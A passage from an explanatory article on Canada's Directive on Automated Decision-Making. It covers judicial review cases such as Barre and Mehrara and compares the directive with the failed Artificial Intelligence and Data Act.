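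The trial register is a set of data files, which suits researchers better than the general public. Scassa recommends a searchable website with a standard page for each system, as in the United Kingdom, and a dashboard like the Dutch one. The full data would remain available to download. Departments would fill in forms with carefully defined terms so that entries could be compared. They would also need a schedule for updates, because a system can change enough to require a new impact assessment.

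The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026. It said in June, in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, that a draft was on schedule. It also promised to publish a summary of the consultation responses in the autumn. The new register had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

According to the plan, the register will include information on how departments train their models, protect privacy, look for bias and measure success. This covers much of what Scassa requested. The information on success will be useful as evidence only if departments publish their results as well as their measures.

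## A policy for government, a statute for business

A fuller register would help outsiders see whether departments follow the directive, but it would give a refused visa applicant no way to make a department comply. The directive is soft law, a term for policies, manuals and guidelines that steer officials but create no legal rights of their own. Statutes and regulations, which courts enforce, are hard law.

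The Treasury Board can penalise a breach of the directive, but people outside government cannot sue a department just because it skipped a bias test. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a 2023 post on his blog Administrative Law Matters, the Canadian administrative law scholar Paul Daly calls the directive non-binding and says it provides no sanctions. He is right as far as people outside government are concerned, but not quite right about how it works inside government.

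A breach of the directive might still help an applicant indirectly. In *Fair Process*, a master's thesis on automated immigration decisions, Tao (2025) notes that the duty of procedural fairness can arise from soft law as well as statutes. The Federal Court has treated some instructions on the immigration department's website as rules that officers must follow. An applicant could therefore argue that the directive shows what a fair process would have looked like. She would still have to prove that her own process was unfair, and the directive would be only part of her case.

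### Scassa's 2021 argument

In *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making*, Scassa examined the directive as an attempt to build administrative law principles into a system before it affects anyone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had stated this aim itself in its 2021 text, where it expected departments' decisions to comply with "procedural fairness and due process requirements". Like the courts, the directive imposes stricter requirements when more is at stake, and Scassa called its impact levels a "sliding scale of impact and obligation".

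According to Tao, Scassa found that the directive contained no right to a hearing, which the law would normally require. It instead offered a right to a human decision-maker, but only for systems rated level III or IV. Tao counted 26 impact assessments published by June 2025 and found that no department had rated its system that high, so the right had not applied to any of those systems.

Scassa also distinguished an explanation of how a system used its data from the reasons a human decision-maker gives for a result. An applicant might learn that a program sorted her file as complex and still not know why the officer doubted her bank statements. Daly cites her article for two other gaps in the directive. It does not address the rule that officials need Parliament's permission to hand their powers to someone else, and it does not address automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's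 output too readily.

Her objection to the directive's legal form is simpler and probably matters more. Scassa reportedly observed that a directive gives no private rights and provides for no independent enforcement. Slaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* includes this observation in its summary of a 2021 account by the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform agency.

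These two faults make each other worse. Applicants have no rights under the directive, so they cannot enforce it themselves if the government does not, and they need such rights more because no independent body enforces it. Enforcement depends on the Secretariat, which also writes the rules and belongs to the same government as the departments it oversees.

Michael Karanicolas, another critic, called the directive's transparency rules a "game-changer" in *To Err Is Human, to Audit Divine* (2019), but he wanted a formal procedure for people and communities to complain about biased results. The Treasury Board could add one to the directive without waiting for a new statute. However, this would solve only half of the problem Scassa identified unless someone outside government heard the complaints.

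### Would legislation do better?

Daly doubts that it would. "Hard law is static law", he writes, so it poorly suits technology that keeps changing. A detailed code can force officials to keep following steps that no longer make sense. He adds that even a well-known statute, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, achieves less than people expect. It gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing, but that right does not apply if a person plays a real part in the decision, and member states can authorise exceptions.

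Canada has its own example in the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which since 2015 has allowed the minister and immigration officers to use an automated system to make decisions. Parliament passed this provision before the department began using machine learning to sort applications, and Tao thinks lawyers could contest whether it covers such systems. The government has never issued regulations to fill in the details.

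The section has aged badly, as Daly would predict, but not because it is rigid. Parliament permitted automation and attached no safeguards that could have gone out of date. A duty to give reasons, or to let someone answer the case against her, does not depend on the software a department uses.

Daly thinks the lack of binding enforcement cancels out the directive's flexibility, and he proposes a specialised watchdog with legal powers. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Regulating AI* (2021) similarly recommended a "smart mix" of hard and soft law. Parliament could put lasting rights and an independent overseer in a statute and leave the technical details to policy. The Secretariat, for example, has lengthened the questionnaire without an Act of Parliament.

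### What judicial review can reach

Even without rights under the directive, a refused applicant can seek judicial review, and this sometimes works well. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), which Daly cites as a success, two women had refugee status as Somalis. The government tried to revoke it, using photo comparisons to argue that they were Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits under other names. The women replied that the comparisons had probably come from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The tribunal rejected this argument and cancelled their status. Justice Go of the Federal Court overturned the decision, mainly because the tribunal had not given adequate reasons for refusing to look into the software.

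The women in *Barre* knew which evidence to challenge, but software that works in the background is harder to contest, as a later case shows. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, had closed her production business during the pandemic and wanted to study management in Canada before starting another. An officer refused her a study permit, seeing no logic in her plan to study and doubting that she would go home, since she was bringing her son. According to the file, the officer had used Chinook, which condenses visa files and supplies ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt.

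In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) set the refusal aside as unreasonable. Justice Battista pointed out that Mehrara's husband was staying in Iran, and that the officer had not explained why taking one close relative and leaving another gave her less reason to return. The officer had also questioned the study plan without addressing Mehrara's detailed account of it.

But she lost her argument about the software. Her lawyers said that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgment and that the court could not review the decision properly without the material Chinook had generated. The judge called the first claim speculative. He rejected the second because he could find the fault just by comparing her evidence with the officer's reasons. He also refused to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence.

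The immigration department deletes the material that Chinook generates every day. Mehrara's lawyers had not asked for an order to produce it because they thought none was left. In a passage that Tao quotes, the judge warned that this deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly if the software had flagged a risk.

Tao is not neutral about this case, because he gave expert evidence for Mehrara. His affidavit ran to 1,105 pages, including exhibits, and the judge found parts of it argumentative and ignored them. Still, the judgment supports Tao's main point. Mehrara got her refusal overturned without learning whether the software had contributed to it, and the ruling did not require the department to change how officers use the software.

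In *Haghshenas*, an earlier case about a work permit for an Iranian entrepreneur, Justice Brown had gone further. He accepted that artificial intelligence had helped assemble material for the decision but held that only the reasonableness of the decision mattered. To hold otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". Tao calls this premature because it was not certain the officer had used Chinook. Most of the judges who heard similar arguments from the same lawyer followed Justice Brown, and several noted the lack of evidence.

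In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about *Mehrara*, Daly concludes that a department need not tell the court more about its technology unless the reasons for a decision suggest that the department used it in a way that might have made the decision unreasonable or unfair. This is difficult for applicants because if software subtly distorts a decision, the reasons probably won't show it, and without such a sign applicants can't get the records that would reveal the problem.

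Some uses of software never come before a judge. Nobody challenges an approval, even if the system approves some groups more readily than others. Daly notes that software used to select people for investigation is also largely beyond review, because the duty of fairness begins only when officials take concrete steps towards a penalty.

A system can also affect cases in ways that no single file would show. The visa system that automatically approves simple applications leaves the harder ones for officers. Daly suggests that officers who see only hard cases may become more suspicious of all of them. A judge who reads only one applicant's file could miss even a strong effect of this kind.

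Applicants also face practical obstacles. Tao reports that people in immigration cases have 15 days to apply for judicial review of a decision made inside Canada and 60 days for one made abroad. They then have 30 days to complete their written case. The court refuses permission in many cases without giving reasons. The government can also settle by offering to reconsider the application. Most people accept because litigation is slow and expensive, so no judge rules on the system in their cases.

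Some of these limits come from Canada's rules rather than from judicial review itself. British public bodies owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose relevant material. Tao suggests that the prospect of disclosure may have encouraged the Home Office to abandon a visa algorithm in 2020 after the campaign group Foxglove took the department to court. Canada has no equivalent duty. If it adopted one, applicants could find out much more without any change to the directive.

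Scassa expected judicial review to continue and thought judges would have to adapt to automated decisions. But she argued that relying exclusively on judicial review "places an undue burden on individuals" when the flaw may lie in a system's design instead of an official's choice in one case. Cases since 2021 mostly support her. A well-informed applicant can successfully challenge the use of faulty technology, as *Barre* shows, but *Mehrara* illustrates how hard it is to get the necessary information.

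Daly's post on *Mehrara* advises critics to focus on access-to-information requests and statutory reform. A statute requiring departments to keep and disclose their records would not soon become obsolete, so this advice need not conflict with Daly's view that hard law adapts badly.

### Why business was to have its own law

In June 2022 the government proposed a statute on AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but wrote it to regulate business. AIDA was one of three statutes in Bill C-27, and the other two dealt with privacy in the private sector. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa (2023) attributed AIDA's shape partly to the limits on federal power and partly to habit.

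The government based AIDA on Parliament's constitutional authority over international and interprovincial trade, so it could not use the bill to regulate provincial governments or the systems they build for themselves. That limit does not explain why AIDA also exempted federal institutions, which Parliament is free to regulate.

Scassa attributes this to Canada's habit of writing separate rules for the public and private sectors. Federal privacy law already worked this way. The Minister of Justice was responsible for the rules on government and the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry for those on business, and the two sets of reforms moved at different speeds. AI policy followed the same pattern, with the Secretariat in charge of the directive and the industry minister in charge of AIDA.

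Scassa accepts that governments and businesses differ in ways that can justify different rules. A visa officer exercises public power and owes applicants procedural fairness, while a bank does not owe its customers the same duty. But she does not think the rules always have to be so separate. The European Union covers both sectors in its data protection regulation and its AI Act, with some adjustments for public bodies. Quebec kept separate privacy laws for the two sectors but reformed them together in 2021 so that they shared definitions and approaches.

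The split matters most when a department buys a system from a company. Scassa thought the company would presumably have had duties under AIDA while it designed and developed the system, but the department would have had none and would have had to look to the directive instead. If the department built the system itself, AIDA would not have applied. The Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt from the directive, could therefore have built a program to select taxpayers for audit without having to follow either set of rules.

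The border agency's ReportIn app shows why a buyer needs its supplier's help to test software. The agency announced the app in November 2024 as an alternative to detention for people facing removal from Canada. The app uses Amazon's Rekognition software to check their faces. According to Tao, the government's peer reviewers found the software hard to test because they could not see how it worked. The directive can require the agency to commission a review, but it places no duties on Amazon. AIDA might have placed duties on Amazon if the regulations had classed the software as high-impact.

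AIDA also excluded any product, service or activity under the control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Scassa objected that the exclusion covered ordinary office uses such as recruitment. National Defence had already drawn criticism for using AI in hiring. The EU's proposed exception covered only systems for exclusively military purposes.

### How the two compare

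The table sets the directive beside AIDA as the government introduced it in June 2022.

| | Directive | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treasury Board policy | Statute, with many essential details left to regulations |
| Who is covered | Federal departments, with exemptions | Mainly businesses that develop, supply or manage AI systems in interprovincial or international trade |
| Risk grading | Four impact levels | One main category, "high-impact", for cabinet to define |
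| Overseer | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry |
| Penalties | Internal discipline | Financial penalties or prosecution |
| Individual recourse | No new rights, but judicial review remains available | No complaints process or right to sue, but remedies under other laws remain available |

AIDA was stronger than the directive mainly on penalties, though it would also have let the minister order a company to undergo an audit, or to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. It was hardly better on the two points in Scassa's 2021 objection, because it gave individuals no right to complain and had no independent enforcer. Turning the directive into a statute would not meet her objection unless Parliament added both.

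Scassa preferred the directive's treatment of harm to AIDA's. AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. The directive's impact assessment also covers effects on communities and the environment. If a hiring program rejects applicants from one ethnic group slightly more often than others, each rejected applicant may struggle to prove that bias was the reason, even though the pattern may be obvious across thousands of applications.

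### Scassa's case against AIDA

Scassa criticized AIDA's oversight most sharply, because the minister who would have enforced the act was also responsible for helping Canada's AI industry grow. The minister could have delegated enforcement to a new AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's own department, without the independence of the Privacy Commissioner. An advisory committee could have given advice, but the minister could have chosen not to publish it.

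This was a conflict of interest even if every minister acted in good faith. An order to shut down a Canadian company's main product would count as a regulatory success but a failure to promote the industry. The Secretariat has a milder conflict over the directive. It belongs to a government that wants to save money through automation, but its job does not include promoting AI companies.

The government called its approach "agile" because regulations are easier to change than statutes. Scassa replied that agile regulation needs an actual regulator who can experiment, measure the results and adjust. AIDA left most of the hard decisions for later, including which systems counted as high-impact. She warned that important parts of the bill might never take effect. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law included a right to sue, but 12 years later the government still had not written the regulations needed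 to bring that right into force.

She also objected that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the bill. She recommended scrapping AIDA and starting again with a proper consultation. In the meantime, the government could give more money and powers to existing regulators, such as the privacy, competition and human rights commissioners. The human rights commissioners, for example, already know discrimination law. The government could also work with the provinces on common standards and consider an independent agency for AI.

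### After AIDA

Bill C-27 died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. This fulfilled the first part of Scassa's recommendation, but it also left businesses without the duties that AIDA would have imposed. LexisNexis Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* (2025) described Canada as having no AI statute and relying on general laws such as the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the private-sector privacy act of 2000.

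The federal government has specific rules for its own automated decisions, but no comparable federal statute covers automated decisions by businesses. A department that buys a system also has to rely on its contract to get information from the supplier, because the duties that the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have placed on developers never came into force.

Some lawyers now want to put safeguards into the statutes that govern particular kinds of decision. Tao reports that in May 2025 the Canadian Bar Association proposed adding rules on AI to the immigration act, including notice, human review, regular audits and enforceable ways to challenge a decision. Tao recommends something similar. Either plan would give visa applicants rights that the directive does not, and Parliament could adopt it without first settling how to regulate AI across the economy. But people claiming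 benefits or disputing a tax assessment would have to wait for changes to other acts.
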